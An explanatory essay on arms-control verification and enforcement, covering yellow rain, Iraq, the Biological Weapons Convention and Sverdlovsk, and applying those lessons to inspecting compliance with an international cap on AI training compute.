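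Further positive results came from Minnesota and from a laboratory at Rutgers University. The US Army then spent a year developing its own test, ran it on more than 80 samples, and found no trichothecenes, even in a powder in which Minnesota had reported relatively large amounts. British government chemists found none in about 70 samples, and neither French nor Swedish laboratories found any.

In January 1982 a British scientist put some yellow rain under an ordinary microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples, and all were mostly pollen. American officials said the Soviets must have added the pollen to help the toxins lodge in victims' lungs, and one official called the result a "very clever mixture".

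Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, doubted this and brought government and university experts together in April 1983. After the meeting, he and a botanist telephoned Thomas Seeley, a Yale entomologist, who said the spots sounded like bee faeces. A pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution had found that no two spots contained the same mixture of pollen, which would be odd in a factory product. The pollen came from plant families common in the region, and the grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them.

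Nobody knew then whether wild Asian honeybees defecated in groups. Meselson, Seeley and a Thai bee specialist, Pongthep Akratanakul, went to Thailand in March 1984 to find out. Near Chiang Mai, bees flying too high to be easily seen dropped hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more within minutes. The next month a US government team went to check, and its doctor and interpreter were caught in a shower of droppings. In 1976, some villagers in the Chinese province of Jiangsu had also mistaken bee droppings for poison from aircraft.

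The illnesses needed a separate explanation, and Meselson suggested mouldy food. Of the 26 positive blood, urine and tissue samples, 23 did date from the end of the dry season, when food was short. He also thought the refugees' testimony was unreliable, with good reason. American interviewers had asked leading questions, and Hmong military leaders had chosen which refugees they met. Jeanne Guillemin, an anthropologist, reviewed 217 interviews and found only five people who described the full set of symptoms in Haig's report.

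The bee theory explains the yellow spots better than it explains the other evidence. Defenders of the American case, as Tucker (2001) describes in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*, argued that trichothecenes can disappear from the surface of a leaf in less than a week, so the later tests may have come too late. Reports of attacks also matched intelligence on Vietnamese and Laotian military operations, and sceptics of the bee theory asked why bees would pick out rebel villages. Meselson answered that the reports came in when American officials were in the camps collecting them. Tucker thought that critics had undermined both the samples and the testimony, but left open whether someone had used a different chemical. Some scholars still want the investigation reopened.

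Canada, Britain and France publicly endorsed the accusation, while Australia openly doubted it. Ten other governments investigated and mostly kept quiet, partly because they worried about the effect on arms control talks. Laos and Vietnam refused entry to a UN team, which reported that it could neither prove the allegations nor disregard the circumstantial evidence. Washington said it had stronger evidence that it could not release. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute replied in its 1986 yearbook that claims of secret evidence deserved no attention.

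The US government had still not withdrawn the charge when Meselson and Robinson wrote in 2008. Roberts thought the affair had led many allies to conclude that they could not trust Washington to get its evidence right. He saw the effects of this distrust in later disputes, including the one over the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which the US destroyed with cruise missiles in 1998. Washington based its claim that the factory had made VX, a nerve agent, on a chemical found in one soil sample collected nearby. Tucker points out that no neutral laboratory had confirmed the result and that nobody had taken control samples.

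The Soviet Union was breaking the BWC on an enormous scale at the time, and a 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk had already given grounds for suspicion. Haig accused it of the wrong violation, which made that well-founded suspicion easier to dismiss.

### Iraq's missing weapons

The yellow rain accusation failed in laboratories, where outsiders could repeat the tests. The American case against Iraq depended more on intelligence that outsiders could not check. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The judgment was plausible, since Iraq had lied to inspectors for years, but government officials disagreed about parts of it. The CIA thought that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for uranium centrifuges, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were for artillery rockets.

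On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the case against Iraq to the Security Council with satellite photographs, intercepted conversations and reports from defectors. His account of mobile biological laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi in Germany codenamed Curveball, whom the CIA had not been able to question. Curveball later admitted that he had made up the story.

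UN inspectors were back in Iraq by then. They carried out more than 700 inspections and found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpiles of banned weapons. The IAEA reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and showed that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) notes that the head of the UN's weapons inspectors put more emphasis on Iraq's failures to comply, while the head of the IAEA put more on its compliance. American, British and allied forces invaded before either body had finished its work.

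After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team of more than a thousand people, searched for the weapons. It found only some old, degraded munitions. Its main report in 2004 concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had given up biological weapons by the mid-1990s. The report also concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to restart work once sanctions ended, and had kept others somewhat unsure about his weapons in order to deter Iran. Governments had little reason to doubt these findings, because they came from an American-led team and contradicted the American case for war.

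Iraq had carried much of the burden of proof. It had destroyed weapons secretly and kept poor records, so it could not show that they were gone, and its obstruction of inspectors made it look guilty. Tucker had described another cause of such errors two years before the war. Policymakers looking for a clear answer tend to disregard the caveats that usually come with intelligence reports.

### A tremor at Lop Nor

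In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had tried to muffle it. China denied this. Another American official then said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nor, China's old test site, and that it was almost certainly an explosion.

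The organisation that runs the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty confirmed the station had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart. The organisation said the events were far too small for it to establish their cause. Its network can identify explosions of roughly 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

By a common rule of thumb for hard rock, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes of TNT, a modest mining blast. But setting off a bomb inside a large cavity, called decoupling, can weaken the signal by a factor of up to about seventy. A decoupled nuclear test of a few hundred tonnes could therefore look much like a small conventional blast in solid rock. Seismic waves cannot show that an explosion was nuclear. Escaping radioactive gas can, but a small, well-sealed test may release none.

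The test-ban treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it. DiNanno spoke one day after New START expired and a few months after Trump called for the United States to resume testing. His claim may be right, and Washington may hold other evidence, but foreign governments could still see why Washington might want the charge believed. They could see a similar motive when Reagan's government, which wanted new chemical weapons, accused Moscow over yellow rain.

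### How much proof is enough?

Tucker proposes different standards of evidence for different responses. Showing that a violation is more likely than not, as in a civil lawsuit, could be enough to express concern publicly or request an inspection. An accuser who wants other governments to impose sanctions should come close to the standard of a criminal trial. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan official whom Tucker interviewed, objected that "the world is not a courtroom", and that with rigid standards no violator would ever be punished. Tucker accepts that governments may have to act on imperfect evidence in a humanitarian emergency, but only if any remaining doubt is not due to careless work.

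How much evidence is enough is mostly a political question, as the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963 show. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the parties would need to inspect some suspicious sites, and each inspection was also a chance to spy. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year. The United States, which had once asked for about twenty, wanted seven. Mark Daley, in his War on the Rocks article on AI monitoring, points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government could accept.

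An expert could not have settled how many inspections were enough, because a seismologist can calculate the odds of catching a secret test but cannot say what odds are good enough. If there were 50 suspicious tremors in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random, three inspections would have a 28% chance of reaching at least one of the tests, seven would have 55%, and twenty would have 93%. Inspectors with good leads would do better.

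The two governments never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Chayes (2021) also links the dispute to failed talks on verifying bans on chemical and biological weapons.

A government can also set its standard after it has seen the evidence. Roberts faulted the United States for poor evidence, but he added that other governments must find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing someone. This is hard to test in a single case because honest doubters and reluctant enforcers make the same objections. France, Germany and Russia, for example, had their own reasons to oppose a war in Iraq in 2003, but their doubts about the American case turned out to be justified.

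Syria is a better test because the OPCW was impartial and had investigated for years. Russia still rejected its findings, and many governments abstained when the OPCW suspended Syria's vote. American satellites could photograph the enormous Krasnoyarsk radar, yet Koch and colleagues report that Washington's allies doubted the violation was serious. They think those allies, had they been parties to the treaty, would not have demanded the radar's removal for more than six years, as the United States did. Better evidence can still remove an excuse for not acting, as it did when NATO governments backed the American accusation over Russia's 9M729 missile after seeing more of the intelligence.

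### Who could certify an AI breach?

If the United States concluded that China had trained a model above the cap in the reference AI agreement, it could respond without convincing anyone else. But the most obvious penalty, cutting off chips and the machines that make them, would need help from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose governments would have to answer to companies that stood to lose sales. If China accused the United States, it would have to persuade many of the same governments, most of them American allies or partners.

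Daley imagines a technical secretariat governed by both parties. AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters would have to keep tamper-evident records, which the secretariat would compare with chip inventories. It could request limited access to a site if something looked wrong. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. The secretariat might be hard to block if it only reported that a cluster's records were inconsistent and left governments to decide whether this was a breach.

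*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sources of evidence, three of them technical. In a method called attestation, security features built into AI chips could log what the chips do and sign the log with a cryptographic key, so that anyone who trusts the chip can detect forgery or alteration. Separate devices could intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. Inspectors could then rerun part of a declared training run on a trusted cluster and check whether the results match.

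Signed logs from data centres could in principle be much better evidence than leaves from Cambodia. Meselson and his colleagues accused the yellow rain chemists of failing to protect their samples, have independent laboratories repeat the analysis, and test adequate controls. A signed log makes tampering evident, and laboratories in countries such as Switzerland and Brazil could all check the same copy. Inspectors could also try their methods on data centres they knew to be compliant, to learn how often they raised false alarms.

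A third state would still have to trust whoever designed and made the chips, and American companies design most of the advanced ones. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with on-chip security. They expect a cheater could get around the chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. The methods are also meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and a run slightly over the cap might fall within the margin of error.

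A more basic limit is that logs cover only chips that inspectors know about. The best evidence of a hidden data centre might instead come from whistleblowers, interviews with staff or national intelligence. Baker and colleagues describe intelligence as "harder for third parties to verify". A violator would choose the route least likely to be detected, so the evidence for the most serious breach might well be the kind that a sceptical government could most easily dismiss.

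One partial remedy is to make obstruction a violation in its own right. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can already presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and an AI agreement could give its inspectors the same power. Proving that a log was missing would be much easier than proving what the chips had been doing. But obstruction doesn't prove that a state is hiding a violation, since Iraq obstructed inspectors when it no longer had the weapons. On Tucker's scale, a missing log would justify demanding access to the site, and perhaps halting work there until inspectors had visited, but not the full penalty for breaking the cap.

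### What monitoring gives away

Each of these checks would also reveal something a rival wants to know. Daley's main claim is that solving one verification problem in AI can make another worse. To check that a run stayed under the cap, a monitor might need to know how many chips a cluster has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. That information could reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading laboratory trains its models.

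Sharing less information would protect a laboratory's secrets only up to a point. Even a series of bare confirmations that the laboratory was under the limit might reveal the timing of its experiments, especially to someone who also had satellite images, power data and job advertisements. The AI that helps inspectors spot a forbidden run would also help them make these inferences, and they could keep the records to analyze later with better systems. Sharing less also leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access.

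Daley's answer is a design requirement he calls filterability. Monitoring should separate proof of compliance from other information, and let the monitored party check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He admits it is conjecture whether anyone can build such a system to withstand a hostile state. He also warns that a country confident of a lasting lead would have little reason to accept monitoring.

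In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Ankit Panda, a nuclear weapons analyst, and James McKeon argue that although technology has limited nuclear verification, the main obstacles have been political, and they expect the same for AI. They say that people who draw on the nuclear experience often confuse the IAEA's checks on civilian activity inside a country with the checks that parties to an arms treaty make on each other. The reference agreement would need both, since each government would have to monitor its own companies and then satisfy the other government.

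Panda and McKeon advise governments to avoid planning for the worst case, to take the tedious work of defining terms seriously, and to begin technical preparations now, even if an agreement looks unlikely. They also propose an exchange among verification experts.

The Joint Verification Experiments of 1988 are an encouraging precedent. The United States had accused the Soviet Union of conducting nuclear tests above the 150-kilotonne limit in a 1974 treaty, and seismologists disagreed about how to estimate the size of a bomb from the size of the tremor. Each government let the other's scientists measure one of its tests on site, in Nevada and Kazakhstan. The treaty entered into force in 1990.

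A similar exchange could measure the risk that worries Daley, though it would not remove it, because an AI laboratory's records reveal far more than a bomb's yield does. American and Chinese engineers could monitor a cluster while it trained a model with no secrets in it, then have a separate team infer as much as it could from the monitoring records. Both governments would learn how much leaks before they had to allow monitoring of a real laboratory.

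## Why has the Biological Weapons Convention never been enforced, and is AI as hard to police?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors, so governments that doubt an accusation have no inspectors' reports to argue over, as they did with Syria and Iraq. It has 189 members, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Its permanent staff numbers about four. No member has ever been formally penalised for breaking it. Yet the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it for more than fifteen years, according to *Russia Biological Overview* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington research group.

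### A ban on purposes

Article I forbids members to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins in kinds or amounts that peaceful work cannot justify. It also forbids weapons designed to spread them. It does not list banned organisms. Wunderlich and colleagues see this as an advantage because a ban that depends on intent stays comprehensive as science advances. The disadvantage is that a flask of anthrax bacteria may be legal or illegal depending on what its owner means to do with it. The INF Treaty, by contrast, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever their purpose.

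A government making an anthrax weapon could give a plausible peaceful explanation for almost everything an inspector might find. Vaccine makers keep the bacteria, and drug companies use the same kind of steel tanks to make antibiotics. Producers of bacterial insecticides dry and mill their product, and makers of inhaled medicines need particles small enough to reach the lungs. Testing a vaccine against inhaled anthrax requires exposing animals to a spray of the bacteria in a sealed chamber. A laboratory that breeds an antibiotic-resistant strain can claim to be looking for a better treatment. Filling a bomb is harder to explain, but in the late 1990s the CIA built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, and American officials defended the work as research into the threat.

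Quantities can sometimes reveal a weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq, who had far wider powers than the BWC gives anyone, visited a plant called Al Hakam, which Iraq said made animal feed. By 1995 they had worked out that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to culture bacteria, in one year, while its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms annually. That summer Iraq admitted making anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin in bulk. The inspectors had not needed to prove what Al Hakam's staff intended, because the quantity was far too large for the stated purpose.

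### Consultation, complaint and no inspectors

The treaty's negotiators finished quickly partly because they left out inspections. Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1969, and the United States supported it because these weapons seemed easier to deal with than chemical ones. The Soviet Union insisted on a single ban covering both until March 1971, and that August the Soviet and U.S. governments submitted identical texts, according to the U.S. Department of State's history of the negotiations. Wunderlich and colleagues write that several governments thought biological weapons had little military value, and that views on verification were too far apart for agreement.

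France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the Biological Weapons Convention by 110 votes to none, partly because it considered the international controls inadequate. The next year, China's representative called the treaty a "sham". In December 1974 Fred Iklé, by then head of the US arms control agency, testified on the treaty before a Senate committee. The Senate approved it unanimously six days later.

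The treaty has two procedures for suspected violations. Under Article V, members promise to consult one another about any problem, and they later agreed on rules for calling a meeting of all members to do so. Under Article VI, a member that finds another in breach may complain to the Security Council. The complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity". If the Council opens an investigation, members must cooperate.

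A country that accuses another of violating the convention needs good evidence before anyone has a duty to help it collect more. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can then veto the investigation. Three of the five permanent members, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, were also the treaty's depositaries, the governments that keep its official records.

Under a separate UN procedure, the Secretary-General can send experts to investigate alleged biological attacks, but they can only establish the facts, and they can't investigate a secret weapons factory unless an attack is alleged. Since 1986 BWC members have also promised to exchange information every year about their laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, but many send nothing, and nobody checks the information that is sent.

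In 1997, Cuba called the first consultative meeting under Article V after accusing the United States of spreading a crop pest over Cuba. The United States denied this, and Wunderlich and colleagues report that the meeting reached no definite conclusion.

### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that around the time Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme, the Soviet government decided to build a large one using the new techniques of genetic engineering. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans had only hidden their work better. Without inspections, the Americans had little chance of proving them wrong.

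From the mid-1970s much of the research took place in Biopreparat, a huge organisation with a civilian cover story, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents. Its staff could plausibly claim that its institutes and factories worked on vaccines and medicines, and some did. The Ministry of Defence ran the larger and more important part of the programme in strict secrecy, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, while the Ministry of Agriculture worked on diseases of crops and livestock. At its height the whole programme may have employed 65,000 people.

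In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax after spores escaped from a military laboratory. At least 64 died. Alibek wrote that one shift had removed a clogged air filter and the next had started the machinery without it. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, which was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people can catch it by eating infected meat. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists hid tissue samples.

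In 1980, American intelligence analysts attributed the outbreak to a germ weapons accident. Some allies and independent experts thought the evidence thin, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. Outsiders did not know whether a gram or several kilograms of spores had escaped, whether 60 or 1,000 people had died, or whether the release was an accident. The Soviet government refused to let investigators into the city, a restricted military area. Matthew Meselson, the biochemist who helped discredit the yellow rain charge, was among the doubters. The National Security Archive thinks that affair probably made him more sceptical of a second accusation from the same agencies.

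Moscow blamed the 1979 anthrax outbreak on tainted meat for more than a decade. Soviet doctors presented this explanation at a public meeting held by the National Academy of Sciences in Washington on 11 April 1988. More meetings were to follow at Johns Hopkins and Harvard, according to *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a memorandum by the American intelligence official Einsel (1988).

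The cover began to fail in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British leaders raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that military researchers had caused the Sverdlovsk epidemic while trying to make a weapon. Alibek left for the United States later that year and gave a much fuller account. Russia, the United States and Britain also agreed to mutual inspections in 1992, but the plan soon stalled.

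Yeltsin's government let Meselson take a team to the city, and the team published its results in *Science* as *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994). Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak. Cases caused by bad meat would have clustered around the places where it was sold and eaten. Outsiders needed fifteen years, two defectors, a change of government and free access to the city to establish what caused the outbreak.

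No member invoked Article VI during any of this, although Iraq's and South Africa's secret programmes also came to light in the 1990s. Since 2021 the US State Department has said in its annual compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive programme, but the United States has not taken that charge to the Security Council under Article VI either.

### The inspection protocol

Sverdlovsk and the revelations that followed made many governments want inspections. Sweden had already tried to add a verification system to the treaty in the 1980s but found too little support. In 1993 a group of government experts concluded that it was technically possible to "enhance confidence" in compliance, and two years later members began negotiating a binding protocol. The protocol would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories and accept visits to them. It would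 also have allowed members to request an investigation of a suspicious site.

In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected the protocol. Other governments were unwilling to continue without the United States, and the talks ended.

American biotechnology companies and defence laboratories feared that inspectors would learn their secrets, and the United States had more secrets to lose than any other country. Its officials also expected the inspections to miss real weapons programmes. This objection is serious because the quantities involved are so small that, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), forbidden work could be "carried out in a closet". Around 1999 the Pentagon tested a similar idea by having a small team build a germ factory in Nevada from equipment on the open market, where the team made a harmless relative of anthrax. When the *New York Times*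 reported the project in 2001, officials called it defensive research. It probably was, but the American government would hardly have accepted the same explanation from Russia.

The protocol's supporters could answer that inspectors didn't need to find every hidden lab to be useful. A programme the size of Biopreparat has to hide inside a legitimate industry, and inspectors would question a factory whose equipment didn't suit its declared product.

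Suppose 1,000 sites have equipment that could make biological weapons, and 5 of them are using it to do so. Inspectors flag 90% of the cheating sites, but they also mistakenly flag 5% of the honest ones, perhaps because a vial is missing or a logbook doesn't add up.

- Cheating sites flagged: 0.9 × 5 = 4.5
- Honest sites flagged: 0.05 × 995 ≈ 50
- Share of flags that are right: 4.5 ÷ 54 ≈ 8%

The inspectors are fairly accurate, yet about eleven of every twelve accusations are false because honest sites outnumber cheating ones by 199 to 1. Catching all five cheating sites would raise the share of correct accusations to only 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to about 31%.

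An 8% chance of cheating is sixteen times the chance for a site picked at random, so a failed inspection would justify a second one. If the second inspection were just as accurate and independent of the first, about 62% of the sites that failed both would be cheating. But in biology the two inspections would rarely be independent, because an honest laboratory with careless records would still have them a month later, and a dishonest one would have the same cover story.

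### Russia's complaint

The only complaint under Article VI came from Russia in October 2022, eight months after it invaded Ukraine. Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories that the Pentagon had helped to fund. The laboratories did public health and veterinary work, and the American funding had started in 2005 under a programme that secured dangerous pathogens left over from Soviet times. A consultative meeting under Article V, held at Russia's request in the summer of 2022, had ended without agreement.

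Russia asked the Security Council to create a commission of its fifteen members to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The three votes against would have been vetoes if the proposal had won the nine votes it needed. Because it fell short, the result doesn't show whether a better-supported complaint could survive.

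Russia was at war with Ukraine, one of the countries it accused, so other governments had good reason to distrust the accusation. The UN's disarmament office also said it knew of no such weapons programme. But the treaty's vagueness helped Russia make the accusation. A laboratory that monitors dangerous diseases stores pathogens, as a weapons laboratory does, and Ukraine had no clean inspection report to point to because the treaty doesn't assign anyone to carry out inspections.

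### Five days left

A month after that vote, BWC members agreed to try again to strengthen the treaty and set up a working group that operates by consensus. Its mandate, quoted in Littlewood and Lentzos (2024), covers "possible legally binding measures". *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), a set of daily reports by the British analyst Richard Guthrie, describes the group's August meeting in Geneva. By the end, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of their draft report.

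Verification was among the difficult issues that remained. Delegates were still negotiating what a further working group on it should discuss and whether the group's proposals could be legally binding. Even if they agreed on everything, the result would be more talks about verification, with no inspectors. The American delegation had raised questions about the phrase "legally binding", although President Trump had told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. Russia and Iran had objected to parts of the report in recent sessions.

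Many of the other disputes concern trade. Article X entitles members to share in the peaceful benefits of biology, and some importing countries want a way to challenge refusals to sell them equipment or materials. Exporters want to keep that decision to themselves. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes this dispute. Delegates have tied progress on a new scientific advisory body to progress on a new body for technical cooperation, so a dispute over one can delay the other. An AI agreement could face the same difficulty, since China objects to American controls on chip exports and might ask for relief from them in exchange for accepting monitors.

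The working group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

Guthrie does not think the treaty has failed. Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared fifty years ago, and he gives the BWC much of the credit. It is hard to know how much the treaty deserves, because most of its members never wanted the weapons.

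### A file of numbers

The purpose of AI work is, if anything, more ambiguous than that of biological work. A germ weapon requires a dangerous germ, but the same chips can train one model to read X-rays and another to break into computer networks. A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell the model's purpose by reading them. Testers can find that a model is good at writing attacks on software, but a bank might want that skill to look for holes in its own systems. After testing, a developer can also add a dangerous skill through further training.

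A trained model's file is also easy to hide. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a forbidden model had been trained, inspectors would find it as hard to locate as a vial of pathogen.

A treaty that banned AI systems with hostile purposes would therefore have the same weakness as Article I. The reference AI agreement avoids this by capping the compute in a training run, whatever the run is for. A developer caught above the cap could not defend itself by saying that the model was meant for cancer research.

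This clarity means the agreement would forbid some harmless large runs and permit some dangerous small ones. Models trained on genetic data, for example, may become useful for designing pathogens with much less compute than a general chatbot needs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, tried to address this. It required developers to report most models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That brought back a little of the purpose test, since someone had to decide which category a model belonged in.

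### Counting chips

Large amounts of compute are hard to conceal. Suppose the cap on a training run is 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might manage 40% of that in a real training run. A run at the cap would need about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,000 chips working for three months. With their cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as a town. Fewer chips would be needed if they were newer, but someone would still have to buy thousands of them, house them and connect them to the grid.

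Chips are also easier to track than germs because they don't multiply. A bacterium that divides every half hour has almost 17 million descendants after twelve hours, so an inspector who weighs a laboratory's stock today knows little about next week's. A few companies design the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and their sales leave invoices.

The records have gaps, however. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of about 140,000. That many H100s in one place could finish a run at the cap in three weeks. Smuggled chips probably end up scattered among many buyers, which makes such a run unlikely, but a government could try to collect them. China is also making more of its own chips, and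 American officials would have no invoices for those.

Even so, inspectors would have a far better start than in biology. Suppose only 50 sites in the two countries could host a run at the cap, and one of them is cheating. Inspectors still catch a cheating site 90% of the time, but they wrongly flag only 1% of honest sites because they are measuring chips and electricity, not judging intentions. On average, they would flag 0.9 cheating sites and about 0.5 honest ones. Roughly 65% of their flags would be right, compared with 8% in the example of the 1,000 biological sites. These numbers are invented, but inspectors would do better because they would have fewer places to look and something to measure.

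### How long would a cap hold?

Algorithmic progress would weaken the cap over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At eight months, a training run that needed 32,000 chips for three months at the start of the agreement would need 4,000 after two years and 500 after four. Those 500 chips would draw well under one megawatt. A great many sites could supply that, so inspectors would again have to deal with the 1,000 sites of the first example, or more.

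The parties could lower the cap as methods improved, if neither blocked the change, but each reduction would subject more companies and universities to it. A fixed cap still does some good if each government mainly wants to avoid falling behind the other, since better methods help both. But if they fear a particular capability, such as designing a new pathogen, better methods will sooner or later make it possible under the cap. A cap might also slow progress, because researchers often need large experiments to find better methods. Nobody has tried one, so the size of that effect is unknown.

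Distributed training weakens a different part of the system. Developers normally put all the chips for a run close together because the chips must exchange data constantly. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which separate groups of chips train their own copies of a model and combine the results only occasionally, so the groups can be far apart. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used related techniques to train a model on computers in several countries. That run used less than a thousandth of the 10^26 operations in the example, and spreading out a run near the cap would be much harder.

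If a training run could be split across eight sites with 4,000 chips each, every site would look like an ordinary data centre to a satellite or an electricity company. The run would need at least as many chips in total, and perhaps more, because splitting it wastes some computation. Splitting would therefore hide a run much better from inspectors who look for enormous buildings than from those who count chips from the factory onwards.

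Inference, which means running a finished model, for instance to answer customers' questions, is the harder problem because a violator can again offer an innocent explanation. Since 2024 developers have made models much better by letting them work longer on each problem, which takes more compute after training and may not count towards the cap. They have also relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces huge numbers of attempted answers and the developer trains it on the successful ones. Producing those attempts is inference too, and from outside the building it looks much like serving customers. A company could say that its 30,000 busy chips were serving customers, and, as with Biopreparat's medicines, that would be partly true.

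Inspectors could rerun a random sample of the supposed customer traffic to check whether the declared model produced those answers. That would expose some false labels, but it would require either showing private conversations to a foreign government's inspectors or building a system that could check the conversations without revealing them.

Alternatively, the parties could limit or at least declare all computing on large clusters, and inspectors could check whether the amount matched the declared business, as they did with the growth medium at Al Hakam. A company with few customers and 30,000 busy chips would look suspicious, but one with hundreds of millions of customers could hide a forbidden training run in its ordinary traffic. The companies with the most customers are often the best able to train a model above the cap.

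## Why do sanctions coalitions weaken over time?

Governments that agree to punish a violation must keep up the pressure for as long as the violator holds out, which may be years. Each year of sanctions brings their countries more lost sales, unpaid debts and diplomatic work. The violator's leaders may believe their survival depends on the weapons, and they rarely lose interest. The enforcing countries, however, change governments and have other crises to deal with.

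Partial success can weaken a coalition further. Suppose a violator's weapons do a nearby state 100 units of harm a year, through danger and extra defence spending, and sanctions cost that state 15 units a year in lost trade. At first the sanctions are clearly worth it. Then the violator gives up 90% of the weapons. The rest do only 10 units of harm a year, which is less than the lost trade, so the state's trade minister argues for lifting the sanctions. That argument ignores the risk that the violator would rebuild. If there is an even chance that it would rebuild everything it gave up, lifting the sanctions adds an expected 0.5 × 90 = 45 units of harm a year. The minister can prove the lost trade from trade figures, but nobody can prove the expected harm, because it depends on what the violator would do.

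For a country on another continent, the weapons might have cost only 5 units a year from the start, so sanctions costing 15 would never have been worthwhile. Roberts thought that most members of a large treaty are in roughly this position whenever one of them cheats. He contrasted this with the Cold War, when Soviet cheating on nuclear arms could have threatened the survival of the United States. He also thought the modern media had further shortened the public's memory, which Iklé had worried was short, although international organisations and other bodies with a lasting interest in arms control partly made up for this.

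Koch and colleagues found that in three of their four cases, the violator generally had much more at stake than the enforcers, and they suspect this matters more than anything else. They chose only cases where someone had cheated or seemed to, so their study can't show how often the threat of a lasting coalition prevents cheating.

### Germany, 1919 to 1936

The Treaty of Versailles, signed in June 1919, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, heavy artillery, submarines and military aircraft. Allied control commissions had the right to inspect any place in Germany at any time. The United States had led much of the negotiation, but the Senate rejected the treaty that November, which left Britain and France to enforce it.

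France had suffered most of the war's destruction and wanted strict enforcement. Britain wanted a stable Germany, feared communism and an overly powerful France, and increasingly thought the treaty was too harsh. When the two acted together, Germany gave way. In 1920 they threatened to occupy German territory if it missed new deadlines for cutting its army, and it met most of their demands. A year later they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, and a new German government accepted their terms.

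Germany destroyed almost all of its tanks and heavy artillery, but it also cheated. The army kept a general staff under another name, and the German committee that the Allies had requested to help the inspectors usually warned sites of surprise visits. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, Germany blocked almost all inspections for most of the year.

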